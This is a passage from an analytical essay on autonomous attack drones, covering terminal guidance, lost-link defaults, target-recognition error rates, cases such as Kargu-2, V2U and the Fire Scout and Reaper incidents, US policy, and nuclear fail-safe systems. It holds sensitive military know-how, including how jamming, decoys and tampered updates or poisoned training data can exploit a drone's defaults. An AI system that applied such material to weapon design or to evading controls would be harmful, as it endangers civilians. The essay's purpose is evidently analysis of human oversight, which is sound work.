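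The share of small quadcopters with terminal guidance is harder to establish. NPR reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use the Lupynis. Azhnyuk puts Ukraine's production of first-person-view drones this year at over 7 million (Kakissis, 2026, *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*). If he is right, even 70,000 guided drones would be about 1% of the total.

Russia is also adopting terminal guidance. In May 2025, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has chosen. Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko of Ukraine's air force has since warned that Russia is fitting similar guidance to the Geran-4, a jet-powered descendant of the Shahed, according to VietNamNet's *Nga tích hợp machine visio trên UAV Geran*. The article cites a jet drone that hit a locomotive in the Odesa region in late September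 as a sign of the guidance's precision. But Russian operators also steer some of these drones by radio, so an operator rather than software may have guided the final approach.

### How long nobody can call it off

The time without recall depends on how far the drone is from its target when the link fails:

time without recall = distance at which contact fails ÷ closing speed

The table assumes a stationary target. Its slowest speed is a Ukrainian soldier's figure for small attack drones, and its fastest is the low end of the Geran-4's usual 300 to 350 km/h.

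| Distance at which contact fails | Drone at 60 km/h | Drone at 100 km/h | Drone at 300 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 6 s | 3.6 s | 1.2 s |
| 500 m | 30 s | 18 s | 6 s |
| 1,000 m | 60 s | 36 s | 12 s |
| 2,000 m | 120 s | 72 s | 24 s |

A drone that locks on to a stationary target from 1,000 meters at 100 km/h and immediately loses its link cannot be recalled during the remaining 36 seconds of flight. From 500 meters, that time is 18 seconds. If the target is driving away at 50 km/h, the closing speed halves and both times double. ZIR's maker claims that its kit can operate autonomously from up to 3 km away, a distance that takes 108 seconds to cover at 100 km/h even if the target is stationary.

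After lock-on, the pilot can still call off the attack until the link fails, provided the system accepts an order to break off. A pilot who locks on at 1,000 meters and loses the link at the edge of a 300-meter jamming circle has 25 seconds to intervene, but cannot stop the drone during the last 11 seconds of its flight.

Jamming prevents the controller from recalling a radio-controlled drone, whether or not it has terminal guidance. Adding terminal guidance makes a drone that has lost contact less likely to miss, which removes a crude protection for anyone near the target. The drone's designers choose whether it breaks off or continues the attack after losing contact, as a later section discusses.

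### When the pilot's choice goes stale

A pilot who locks on to a truck has judged that it is a proper target and that nobody nearby makes the attack wrong. The tracking software, if it works, keeps the drone aimed at that truck, but it doesn't check whether anyone has since come near. In 36 seconds a person on foot covers about 50 meters and an ambulance at 50 km/h covers 500, so an ambulance that was outside the picture at the lock can be next to the truck at impact.

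Azhnyuk told NPR that his drones were no more likely to rise up than a warehouse full of artillery shells. Nobody can call back a fired shell either, and one aimed at a target 20 km away flies for roughly a minute. Armies have accepted that for more than a century, which is the best argument that a gap of 18 or even 36 seconds changes little.

But unlike a shell, which lands where it was aimed, a locked drone follows its target. If a targeted truck drives away and an ambulance stops in the same spot, a shell would hit the ambulance, while a drone would follow the truck. If the truck pulls up at a hospital entrance, the drone explodes there, whereas a shell would have hit the empty road. The drone is better at hitting what the pilot chose, but more dangerous when that target moves toward civilians.

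Whether the pilot's choice is out of date therefore depends on the target as well as the time elapsed. Little is likely to change around a tank in an open field in 18 seconds, so the pilot's decision still applies. More could change around a truck approaching a village. A person is the hardest case, because a soldier can raise his hands in a second. Attacking him would then be unlawful, and the software would have to recognize the gesture and stop. CSIS lists infantry, civilian cars and minivans among the targets that ZIR can identify.

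The software can also break the link between the pilot's choice and the strike by swapping one target for another. If a truck disappears behind smoke or trees for a few seconds, some systems search for it again. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) explained that the software can head for whatever most closely matches an image in its memory. In a convoy of ten identical trucks, that could easily be a different truck. This may be acceptable if the pilot meant to attack any truck in the convoy, but not if the pilot chose the third truck because the fourth was carrying prisoners. A drone that can switch from one target to another of the same type is close to choosing its own targets, and so to leaving the American semi-autonomous class.

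Sometimes the pilot has little basis for choosing the target in the first place. Ukraine maintains that a human must make every decision to strike, according to Pavlov and Hunder. Yet a user quoted by Radio Svoboda in October 2026 praised software that spots a target from a kilometer away and puts a square around it when the pilot may not see it. A pilot who approves that square has technically selected the target. But if he can see only a smudge on a road, he is relying on the software to tell a military truck from an ambulance, even if the link holds until impact.

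## Drones that fly and choose targets without contact

Terminal guidance begins only after a pilot has brought the drone within sight of a target and marked it. To carry out a whole mission without contact, the drone's software must also find the way there and choose what to attack. Many weapons can navigate on their own but can't choose a target, and press reports often fail to distinguish the two abilities.

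### Finding the way by camera

A drone without satellite signals can estimate its position from inertial sensors, but their small errors add up. If an accelerometer is wrong by 0.01 meters per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the error in meters is:

position error = ½ × 0.01 × (seconds since the last fix)²

The drone's position error grows to 18 meters after one minute and 1.8 km after ten, so it has to check its position from time to time. It can do this with a camera, because jamming doesn't change what the ground looks like.

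Before launch, the crew loads satellite images of the route, with coordinates attached. In flight, the computer photographs the ground, uses altitude and heading to scale and rotate the photo, and looks for the matching place in the satellite images. *SWA-PF* (2025), a paper on locating drones without satellite navigation, describes two ways of doing this. Template matching slides the photo across the satellite images and scores the similarity pixel by pixel. Feature matching picks out distinctive points in the photo, such as road junctions or the corners of roofs, and searches the satellite images for the same points in the same arrangement. The best match gives the drone's coordinates, which the software uses to correct the inertial estimate of its position.

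The search gets harder the longer the drone goes without a fix. With a map of one pixel per meter, a drone that could be anywhere in a 200-meter square has 40,000 positions to compare. In a 2 km square it has 4 million, and many more of them look alike. *SatFix* (2026), a method that works out position and heading from a single picture taken at an angle, also needs a rough estimate of the region the drone is in.

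The technique dates from the 1980s, when American Tomahawk missiles compared the ground with a stored reference photo, according to OBOZ.UA. Newer software can follow many landmarks instead of relying on one picture. Ordinary Google images are good enough for basic navigation, according to Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian presidential adviser.

The method works less well when the ground no longer resembles the stored image. Light, season and the length of shadows affect its accuracy, and it performs worse at night, according to UNN's *How the Russians made their "Gerans" even more dangerous*. Over open sea, there is nothing to match. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) avoids some of these problems by matching the outlines of buildings to maps of their footprints, but this helps only where there are buildings.

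### Picking something to attack

A weapon that chooses its own target compares its sensor data with a target profile, a generalized description of a type of target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) used the term in a 2021 statement reproduced by Rešlová in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The person who launches the weapon does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack.

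If the drone uses a camera, the target profile is usually a neural network that gives each object it detects a label and a score as the drone flies over an area. The software discards objects that score below a threshold, ranks the rest by a priority list and passes the highest-ranked one to terminal guidance.

When real targets are rare, even a good network can mistake many civilian vehicles for military ones. Suppose an area contains 5 military trucks and 500 civilian ones, and the software recognizes 90% of the military trucks but mistakes 1% of the civilian ones for military. On average it will flag 4.5 military trucks and 5 civilian trucks, so more than half of the flagged trucks will be civilian. A stricter threshold might recognize only 60% of the military trucks and mistake 0.1% of the civilian ones. It would then flag an average of 3 military trucks and 0.5 civilian ones, so only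 one in seven flagged trucks would be civilian, but the drones would miss more of the military trucks. On a supply road with no civilian traffic, either threshold would be acceptable.

### Harpy: a narrow profile and a long wait

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defense radars. A crew fires it from the ground into a target area, where it can circle for up to nine hours and dive onto any radar whose emissions it detects. The company has advertised it as an autonomous weapon.

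The Harpy's target profile is simple enough to rule out many errors. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told The Verge that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack. But airports and merchant ships also use radar, and a radar signal gives no information about who is standing beside the antenna. A Harpy fired at 8 a.m. may not explode until 5 p.m., whereas with terminal guidance, usually only seconds pass between the pilot's decision and the strike.

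It is less certain whether anyone fired a Harpy in Libya. Based on pictures of wreckage, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) listed one, with more than 80% confidence, among the weapons that reached the government side. It named no country as responsible.

The Turkish company STM has since built a version of its Kargu drone that homes on radio signals, and it reports that in field tests the drone located an enemy pilot by his transmissions. Radio signals fit a far broader range of targets than air-defense radar does, because ambulance crews and taxi drivers transmit too. STM calls this version "fully autonomous" but says the final dive in the test took place "under operator control".

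### Kargu-2: a claim that wreckage cannot settle

The UN panel's report on the Kargu-2 in Libya is vaguer than the debate it started. It attributed the attacks near Tripoli in 2020 to unmanned combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to be able to attack without a data connection, but it did not establish that any particular attack happened without one. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, June 2021) noted that the panel had not said for certain that such weapons killed anyone.

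The panel was poorly placed to find out whether the drones had flown without contact with an operator. Theatrum Belli, a French military affairs site, pointed out that the panel worked mostly at a distance, from testimony and social media, because of the war and the pandemic. It is hard to see how anyone could know without intercepts of the drones' radio traffic. Wreckage doesn't help either because, as Kallenborn put it, a Kargu-2 in autonomous use looks exactly like one in manual use.

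STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, replied that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike, according to EurAsian Times. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defense procurement agency, argued that the Turkish armed forces have an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Neither answer fully addresses the panel's claim. Güleryüz described a mode that needs a working link, but a drone can also have the mode the panel described, which does not need one. Demir described Turkish procedure, which does not establish what happened in Libya. STM had also advertised the drone's onboard software for use against targets such as vehicles and people.

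The best-supported conclusion is that the Kargu-2 could probably attack without contact, and that nobody has shown publicly that it did.

### V2U: known parts, inferred behavior

Russia began using the V2U, a small fixed-wing attack drone, in February 2025. Its key feature is the ability to search for and select targets autonomously, according to Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, quoted in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, June 2025). The drone was in active use around Sumy at the time.

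Ukrainian specialists took the V2U apart and documented its hardware. It carries a camera, a single GPS module and a Chinese minicomputer built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin processor, and it navigates by comparing camera pictures with stored photographs of the terrain. Calibre Defence wrote that such a computer can run recognition software, but that autonomous attacks depend on whether the developers have trained that software effectively. Ukrainian intelligence found the same processor in a Russian cruise missile and inferred only that it "may indicate" AI, according to *The DIU detected an Nvidia Jetson Orin in the S-71 "Monochrome"*.

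The V2U can apparently work without contact. UNITED24 Media reports that an operator can also take over and fly it by its camera, connecting through a Ukrainian mobile-phone SIM card. Its crew can therefore decide on each flight how much contact to keep.

### Susanin: navigation, not target choice

The newest Russian case is an image-matching navigation unit called Susanin. Reports in September 2026 described it on the jet-powered Geran-5, and in October Beskrestnov described it on both the Geran-4 and the Geran-5.

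Better evidence came from a Geran-5 of the K5-K version that came down almost intact in a Ukrainian field. Its Susanin unit was a cheap Chinese microcomputer in a plastic case, connected to a dual-band camera, according to UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5*. The drone cruises at more than 450 km/h, has a range of 1,000 km and carries a 90 kg warhead. It also has an inertial system, a 16-element satellite antenna and a modem for a mesh radio network, so Susanin supplements the other ways of navigating. UNN describes Susanin as a backup that is less accurate than satellite navigation.

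Andrei Filatov, a Russian war correspondent, told Gazeta.Ru that the system lets Gerans follow the ground beneath them, and that few are shot down once they get 100 km past the front. The first claim fits the captured hardware. The second is a Russian estimate, and it concerns air defense more than navigation. None of this evidence suggests that Susanin chooses targets, since a drone can use stored images to reach a power plant that a planner in Russia picked the day before.

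Ukraine has similar navigation and has gone further with target recognition. According to its defense ministry, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, operators fly medium-range drones to an assigned grid square, where onboard software takes over. The software matches roads and rivers with satellite images, identifies equipment, marks a target and guides the dive. The ministry did not mention a person confirming the target. If no one does, the drone chooses its own target within the grid square a person chose, despite Ukraine's position that humans make every decision to strike.

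### The orders move to the workshop

A pilot with a link to a drone can give it orders throughout the flight. If the drone flies without contact, the controller must load all its instructions before takeoff, so files that look like technical settings become its orders.

| Prepared before launch | What it determines | What an error can do |
|---|---|---|
| Map images | Where the drone calculates that it is | Send it to search the wrong district |
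| Search area | Which ground it searches | Put civilian or friendly vehicles within its reach |
| Target list | Which kinds of object it attacks, and in what order | Make a whole category, such as minivans, a target |
| Software version | How it recognizes objects, and what score is enough | Make it attack objects that last week's version ignored |

Mission planners choose the route and the area. In Ukraine, planning software helps them find paths around radars and jammers. The target list and the threshold for attacking may come from engineers who have never seen the district and don't know which vehicles its farmers drive. If an engineer lowers the threshold so that fewer drones return without attacking, every drone that gets the update behaves differently, and the commander who orders the launch may not know it.

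Drones that fly without contact can be corrected only before launch. At 150 km/h, a 200 km flight takes 80 minutes. A commander who learns at noon that refugees are on a road can keep the next drones away from it, but not those that took off at 11:30. To find out why a drone hit a bus, investigators would need the exact map, target list, search area and software version it carried, so an army that doesn't keep these has an incomplete record of its own orders.

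How tightly the search area and target list can bind the weapon is a matter for a later section.

### One supervisor and twenty drones

One operator can launch many drones because software does the steering. In a live-fire test at Polatlı in Turkey, 20 Kargus flew to the target area under one person's supervision, split into three groups and hit designated targets, according to TurDef's *Single-drone era ends as STM tests live swarm strike*. The test is evidence that one person can manage 20 flights. Judging 20 targets is much harder, and the test required little judgment because the targets were already designated on a firing range.

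A simple ratio gives a ceiling on the number of drones:

drones per supervisor = time between requests from one drone ÷ time to handle a request

If each drone needs a decision every 10 minutes and the supervisor takes 20 seconds to make it, one person could handle 30 drones, provided the requests arrive evenly. But a swarm reaches its target area all at once. If 20 drones each find a target at the same moment, the last request waits more than six minutes, and a moving target may have left by then. To keep up, the supervisor has to approve each target in a second or two, which leaves no time to check whether it is an ambulance.

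Rare contact makes it harder for a supervisor to stop an attack. Suppose a drone can reach its supervisor for one minute in every ten, and 18 seconds pass between its choice of a target and the impact. The two will be in contact at some point during those 18 seconds in about 13% of attacks, sometimes too briefly for the supervisor to react. In the other 87%, nobody can stop the attack, even though a person is officially on the loop. The supervisor can only read the reports afterward and change the files for the next launch.

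Drones that coordinate also need to communicate with one another. In 2025, STM demonstrated six Kargus that it said communicated in real time while splitting up between a mock vehicle and a group of dummy soldiers (STM, 2025). An opponent can jam that traffic or try to join it, so a swarm that has lost contact with its controller may still have a radio link to defend.

### Can anyone hijack a drone that has no link?

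A drone that accepts no commands in flight is immune to forged commands. Beskrestnov goes further and says that electronic warfare doesn't affect a drone that navigates by images of the terrain. This is true of the navigation method, though a laser or smoke can still blind the camera. It is less true of whole drones, since some also have communications hardware, such as the V2U's SIM card and the K5-K's mesh modem. For full protection, a designer has to leave out the radio receiver or switch it off, which means nobody can recall the drone during the flight.

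Even then, an opponent who cannot reach the drone by radio can work on what its sensors detect.

A drone that attacks whatever fits its target profile will also attack a good decoy. Ukraine's defense ministry claims that its software distinguishes real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, but it published no error rates, and a defender can add a heater to an inflatable tank. Usually a decoy only wastes the drone. But someone who puts a radar transmitter beside a hospital has in effect chosen where a Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, will strike, without needing any access to the drone.

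Russian crews have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes, apparently to confuse recognition software trained on ordinary shapes and camouflage. Paint can hide a truck from a drone, and in principle other changes could make a harmless vehicle look like a target. Misleading the drone's navigation is harder, because a defender would have to fake many landmarks along the route, and the software can reject a match that places the drone 5 km from where it was a few seconds earlier. Snow, smoke or many new craters can more easily prevent a match, and the drone's inertial error then grows again.

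**Captured drones.** Each drone that lands intact gives the opponent a copy of its software to study. Ukrainian intelligence published a 3D model of the K5-K and nearly a hundred of its foreign components, LB.ua reports. Someone who could read its memory would find images of the route. With the recognition software from a drone like the V2U, engineers could test paint and dummies on a bench until they found what fools it, and the same trick would work against every drone running that version. Encrypting the memory helps, but the drone has to decrypt it in flight, so the key is on board.

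An opponent could poison a drone's updates by tampering with the files before launch. A changed map could shift the search area onto a friendly position. A subtler attack could add doctored pictures to the training data so that the network ignores any vehicle with a certain mark on its roof. No confirmed case involving these drones is public, and the threat has so far been inferred from how the software reaches them. The malware at Creech Air Force Base spread on hard drives that the Air Force had approved. Digital signatures let a drone reject files from outsiders, but they can't detect a bad file signed by an authorized engineer.

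Having no link protects a drone against radio hijacking but not against other kinds of takeover, such as tampering before launch. Tampering takes longer to arrange than hijacking and gives the opponent less freedom, but one success can affect thousands of drones, and their rightful controller cannot call them back once they are in the air.

### Why the makers still want an operator

In 2026, developers who profit from selling autonomy were still arguing for keeping a person involved. One expert interviewed by UNN warned that if a drone flies 200 km on its own, a system error on the way could cause it to attack friendly forces or civilians. He preferred that an operator guide the drone to the target area and let it search only there. Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst, said the problem was that the software doesn't understand the situation the way an operator does.

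These objections apply to present technology, and better software could weaken them. American practice is also partly based on them. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could pursue a selected target after losing contact, but operators flew most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. Just Security argues that such restraint often results from unsolved technical problems, including unexpected interactions with the surroundings and enemy hacking.

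Iryna Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone and missile maker Fire Point, believes that a human should make the final decision, even though she said her company's system can recognize a target and approach it after a long loss of contact. Fire Point matches camera images with a map for the final correction. Her view is about who should decide, so a low error rate would not settle it. She also has customers who want to hear this view, though that doesn't make it insincere.

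Both arguments have the same problem over long distances, where the link is least reliable and the operator is most needed. If the operator's role ends when the drone reaches the search area, as the expert proposed, he can prevent a navigation error over 200 km of countryside but cannot see which truck the drone then picks.

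## What the machine does when contact is lost

An operator who hands control to the software at the edge of a search area knows when he will lose contact. But jamming, a hill or a snapped fiber can also cut him off without warning, so designers must decide in advance what the drone does next. Engineers call this loss of contact a lost link, and they call the behavior the drone falls back on its default.

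The machine first has to detect the loss. A ground station usually sends messages many times a second, even when the pilot isn't moving the controls, and onboard software tracks the time since the last valid one. If the gap exceeds a fixed waiting period, the default starts. If a station sends ten messages a second and jamming destroys half of them at random, a one-second waiting period would trigger the default by chance about three times in a ten-minute flight. A three-second period would do so about once in 350,000 such flights, but a drone flying at 100 km/h would travel 83 meters before reacting.

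### From turning back to attacking

A default is fail-safe if lost contact makes the machine stop, return or disarm. It is fail-deadly if lost contact lets an attack continue or triggers one. The table is ordered roughly from fail-safe to fail-deadly.

| Default | What can still go wrong | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch point | The drone leads the enemy to its crew, or cannot navigate | Fail-safe |
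| Land or cut the motors | It falls on someone, or the enemy captures it intact | Fail-safe |
| Circle and wait for the link | It is easy to shoot down, and its fuel runs out | Fail-safe until the fuel is gone |
| Self-destruct | The blast or debris hits people below | Fail-safe over empty ground |
| Go on to the marked target | Nobody can call off the attack | Fail-deadly, for a target a person chose |
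| Search for a new target | The software picks the wrong one | Fail-deadly, for a target nobody chose |
| Start an attack because of the silence | A broken radio starts it | Fail-deadly in the strictest sense |

Betaflight, open-source software that flies many small drones, lets the builder choose among cutting the motors, descending on low power and a "GPS Rescue" that heads back toward the takeoff point. The rescue needs satellite signals, which the enemy may be jamming as well, so drones near the front often just come down.

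"Fail-safe" describes what happens to the attack, and bystanders may still be in danger. A drone that turns back is still carrying its explosive.

Designers can also combine defaults. A long-range drone might circle for ten minutes in case the link returns and then fly home, but continue the attack if the pilot has already marked a target.

### Two American aircraft that strayed

On August 2, 2010, US Navy operators lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing up to 1.4 tons, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. It was programmed to return to base if that happened, FlightGlobal (2010) reported. Instead it flew 23 miles (37 km) the wrong way, into the restricted airspace around Washington, according to a Navy captain quoted in The Register's *Robot kill-chopper goes rogue above Washington DC!* (2010). The operators switched to another ground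 control station and regained control after about 20 minutes, when the helicopter was about 40 miles from the city, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. At the same speed and on a straight course, it would have reached Washington about 35 minutes later.

A Navy officer said the return routine "did not happen as planned", according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. The Navy blamed a software anomaly. The Register reported that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start the routine, canceling the return. The software may then have treated the link as restored and kept the helicopter on course pending further commands, which did not arrive. The helicopter did carry out one part of its default response by transmitting the code that warns air traffic controllers of lost communications.

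Engineers who test each mode separately can miss this kind of error because it lies in the switch from one mode to another. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires testers to identify any new operating states when engineers change a weapon's software. If the change affects which state can follow which, they may have to test the whole weapon again.

The Navy noted that its Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006. Flight hours are a poor measure of the lost-link default's reliability, because only flights on which the link fails test it. If the link had failed 20 times in those hours, a single stray flight would be a 5% failure rate.

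Some faults leave the machine unable to carry out any default response to lost contact. In 2006 a Predator B belonging to the US border authorities crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The Register attributed the crash to operator error and lost communications. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot had accidentally shut off the fuel while moving control from one console to another.

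The Air Force had to use force to stop a much more dangerous aircraft. On September 13, 2009, controllers lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, gives no cause and reports only that a manned aircraft "took proactive measures" when the drone stayed on a course that would take it out of the country. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) gives more detail, drawn from Pentagon documents that WikiLeaks published and The New York Times reported on. The Reaper was heading for Tajikistan, and repeated attempts to regain control had failed. An F-15E fighter knocked out its engine with a Sidewinder missile. The controller recovered the link at the last minute and steered the drone into a remote mountainside.

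An Air Force spokesman said the order to fire came only after "exhausting all options", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*. Drone Wars UK's *Drone crash database* lists a similar case from May 2023, when Ukrainian defenders had to shoot down one of their own Bayraktar TB2s over Kyiv after its crew lost control of it.

The F-15E was in effect a fail-safe outside the drone. It worked because only one drone had gone astray, it was large and slow, and the United States had fighters ready in the area. No air force could send a fighter after each of several hundred small drones.

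### The American rule and its missing sentence

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive included a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications failed or degraded, such a weapon must not "autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorized operator had not already selected. A drone whose pilot had marked a truck could continue its attack on that truck, but it could not choose another on its own.

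The 2023 text omits the sentence, though other provisions cover some of what it did. A drone meant to search for a new target after losing contact would have an autonomous mode. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the new text requires senior review of any weapon with such a mode.

The 2023 directive also requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A drone without a link can't get that input, so it must end the engagement, but only if it would otherwise exceed those limits.

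The legal change is smaller than it looks. Under the 2012 text, three senior officials could approve a weapon that fell outside the lost-contact rule, so a drone that picks new targets while out of contact goes through the same kind of review under both versions. Horowitz told reporters the revision was "not a major policy change," according to Breaking Defense.

The loss of the old sentence matters more to engineers. That sentence was a design requirement that a tester could check by cutting the link and watching whether the weapon attacked something nobody had chosen. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends instead on what its users intend. If a drone's tracking software slips from the marked truck to a different one after the link fails, the drone still counts as semi-autonomous because nobody intended the switch. The mistake falls under the general duty to reduce unintended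 engagements to an acceptable level.

Supervised autonomous weapons raise a harder problem. In 2012 they were exempt from senior review only when defending manned bases and vehicles, where, Scharre explains, people nearby could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 text no longer requires anyone to be near the weapon, so an operator may supervise it over a network. If the network fails, there may be nobody close enough to shut the weapon down.

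The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and it lists jamming among the causes of failure. Taken literally, this definition requires a distant radio-controlled weapon to stop shooting when it loses its link. Designers have a strong reason not to build it that way, because an enemy could then disable a base's defenses by jamming them before an attack. The department's directive does not resolve this conflict, and the White House did not mention lost communications when it ordered an update in June 2026.

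### Operation Spiderweb

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 small quadcopters from trucks near air bases deep inside Russia. The pilots controlled them through Russian mobile-phone networks, which Russia could have jammed or switched off. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. US officials told Reuters that the raid hit about 20 and destroyed about 10.

The operators chose the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security. Each drone also had software to adjust its course after losing the signal, identify and rank targets with its camera, and explode on impact. The SBU similarly said that a drone that lost contact continued along a planned route to its assigned target. Nobody has published how many drones had to do this, so the destroyed bombers are not evidence of how well the fallback worked.

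American policy doesn't bind Ukraine, but the raid is a useful test case for the 2012 rule. If an operator had marked a row of bombers and the software attacked the nearest one, it was only ranking targets a person had selected. If it attacked whatever looked like a bomber once contact was lost, it was selecting targets itself. The public descriptions are consistent with either possibility.

Few targets suit a fail-deadly default better than bombers parked on a military airfield, because they will not move near civilian sites such as hospitals and few civilians are around them. Most errors would have wasted a drone on a decoy or an aircraft that was already burning. A return default would have been useless, since the drones had no crew in Russia to return to.

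### When carrying on is worth the risk

A short calculation shows why a parked bomber and a truck near a village call for different defaults. Suppose the controller has chosen a target and then loses contact. Let V be the value of a right strike and H the harm of a wrong one, in the same units. Let q be the probability that the controller would have called off the strike if the link had held. If breaking off counts as zero, then:

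expected value of continuing = (1 − q) × V − q × H

Continuing is better than breaking off when this is above zero, which means when V is greater than q × (V + H). The drone should therefore continue only if:

q < V ÷ (V + H)

If a wrong strike does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, V is 1 and H is 20, and the limit is 1/21, or 4.8%. With H at 100, it falls to 1%. If a wrong strike does a quarter as much harm as a right one does good, as might be true on an airfield, the drone should continue unless q is above 80%.

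If the drone's misses are harmless, its accuracy doesn't affect the limit, because hitting half as often halves both the expected good and the expected harm.

The probability q rises with the time since the pilot last saw the target. Suppose that on a road through a village, something that would make the pilot turn away, such as an ambulance pulling up, happens on average once every ten minutes. Then, with t in seconds:

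q = 1 − e^(−t/600)

This reaches 4.8% after about 29 seconds. A drone at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 meters and 36 to cover the last 1,000, so it should finish the attack if it loses contact at 500 meters and break off if it loses contact at 1,000. On empty steppe, where such a change might happen once in ten hours, the limit would be about 29 minutes.

Breaking off an attack can have value, since a reusable bomber drone that flies home can attack again. If that value is W, the limit becomes (V − W) ÷ (V + H), so W = 0.5 lowers it from 4.8% to 2.4%. If the drone destroys itself instead of returning, its price is lost, so W is negative and the limit rises a little.

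H is the formula's weak point, because nobody can measure a supply truck and an ambulance crew in the same units. H reflects how much risk to bystanders the controller will accept, so a ruler who accepts any amount can set it near zero and get a drone that always carries on. The law of armed conflict also forbids some trades altogether. A commander who knows that the target is now an ambulance may not attack it, whatever V is, so the formula applies only to the risk taken by someone who cannot know whether the target has changed.

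The reason for the silence also matters. A jammer beside the target is some evidence that the target is military, which lowers q. But a commander who has just agreed to a cease-fire would try to reach every drone at once, and a jammed drone cannot tell whether its commander is doing so.

### Nuclear forces and silence

Nuclear planners, facing the always/never dilemma, have tried opposite defaults for lost contact. In the late 1950s the US Strategic Air Command adopted a procedure first called fail-safe and later positive control. On warning of an attack, bombers would take off toward the Soviet Union but fly only to a set point outside its borders, where crews had to turn back unless they had received a valid coded order to continue. A false alarm would therefore not lead to an attack, even if headquarters could not reach the bombers to recall them.

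An enemy could have stopped the bombers by blocking the launch order, so from the 1960s the Air Force kept rockets with radio transmitters ready to broadcast it from high above the earth.

Code locks apply the same default to the weapon itself. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe. Later models disable themselves after several wrong codes. Officers who feared that the code would never arrive had a motive to weaken such safeguards. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that until 1977 the Air Force had set the comparable code on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, but the Air Force denied it.

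In Britain, each new prime minister secretly decides what the country's four missile submarines should do if an attack destroys the government, and writes the instructions by hand in a letter to their commanders. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that such an attack has happened, and one of the checks is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. The options are said to include retaliating, holding back, leaving the decision to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened. British crews need no code from shore to fire, so they can follow the letter even after losing all contact.

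The Soviet Union came closest to a fail-deadly default with Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on such systems, and from *The Dead Hand*, a book by the journalist David Hoffman. Leaders could switch Perimeter on in a crisis. Sensors then monitored Soviet soil for light, tremors and radiation from nuclear explosions, while other equipment checked the links to the General Staff. If the sensors detected explosions and the links were dead, launch authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would cross the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. According to Hoffman, Soviet designers also considered a version without the officers but never built it.

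Silence alone would have been a very unreliable trigger. Suppose, for illustration, that in a given year the chance of an attack that destroys the leadership is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a communications breakdown without any attack is 1 in 10. Then only about 1% of silences would mean an attack. If the sensors also have to report explosions, and do so falsely in one breakdown out of 1,000, the share rises to about 91%. Even with both conditions met, there would still be about a 9% chance that no attack had happened, which is a strong argument for having the officers in the bunker.

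Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly deter anyone. The section on autonomous enforcers covers what a ruler might gain by announcing retaliation that nobody can stop.

### How an opponent can use a known default

If every drone turns back when it loses contact, anyone with a jammer can stop the mission. The jamming only has to last slightly longer than the drone's waiting period to start the return. An enemy can also exploit each fail-safe default: it can follow a returning drone to its crew, shoot down a circling one, or search a landed one for keys and software. Iran's disputed account of how it captured the RQ-170 amounts to exploiting a return default.

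A machine with a fail-deadly default attacks when it loses contact, even if the cause is a flat battery in the ground station or a fault in a satellite network. If the Navy's test boats that lost Starlink off California had been armed and set this way, about two dozen of them would have begun an attack that nobody wanted.

An opponent can also cut the radio link deliberately. Once a pilot has locked on to a truck, its driver could head for a hospital entrance and switch on a jammer. The pilot would want to call off the attack, but the drone, out of contact, would continue it, and the opponent would have pictures of a bombed hospital. Because the opponent can create this situation on purpose, an estimate of q based on ordinary traffic is too low. The 29-second limit still helps, because at 50 km/h the driver can only reach a hospital within about 400 meters.

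A default response to lost contact can be kept secret only while few people see it used. No outsider has read a British prime minister's letter to submarine commanders, but front-line troops watch thousands of drones lose contact and can examine the software of those that land.

An army could instead program some drones to turn back when they lose contact and others to carry on. Suppose that by switching on a jammer, the enemy loses the equivalent of a fifth of the truck's value, because doing so reveals the jammer's position. Jamming is then worthwhile whenever more than a fifth of the drones would turn back. To remove the incentive to jam, at least four in five would have to carry on, which would lead to most of the wrong strikes that would occur if they all did.

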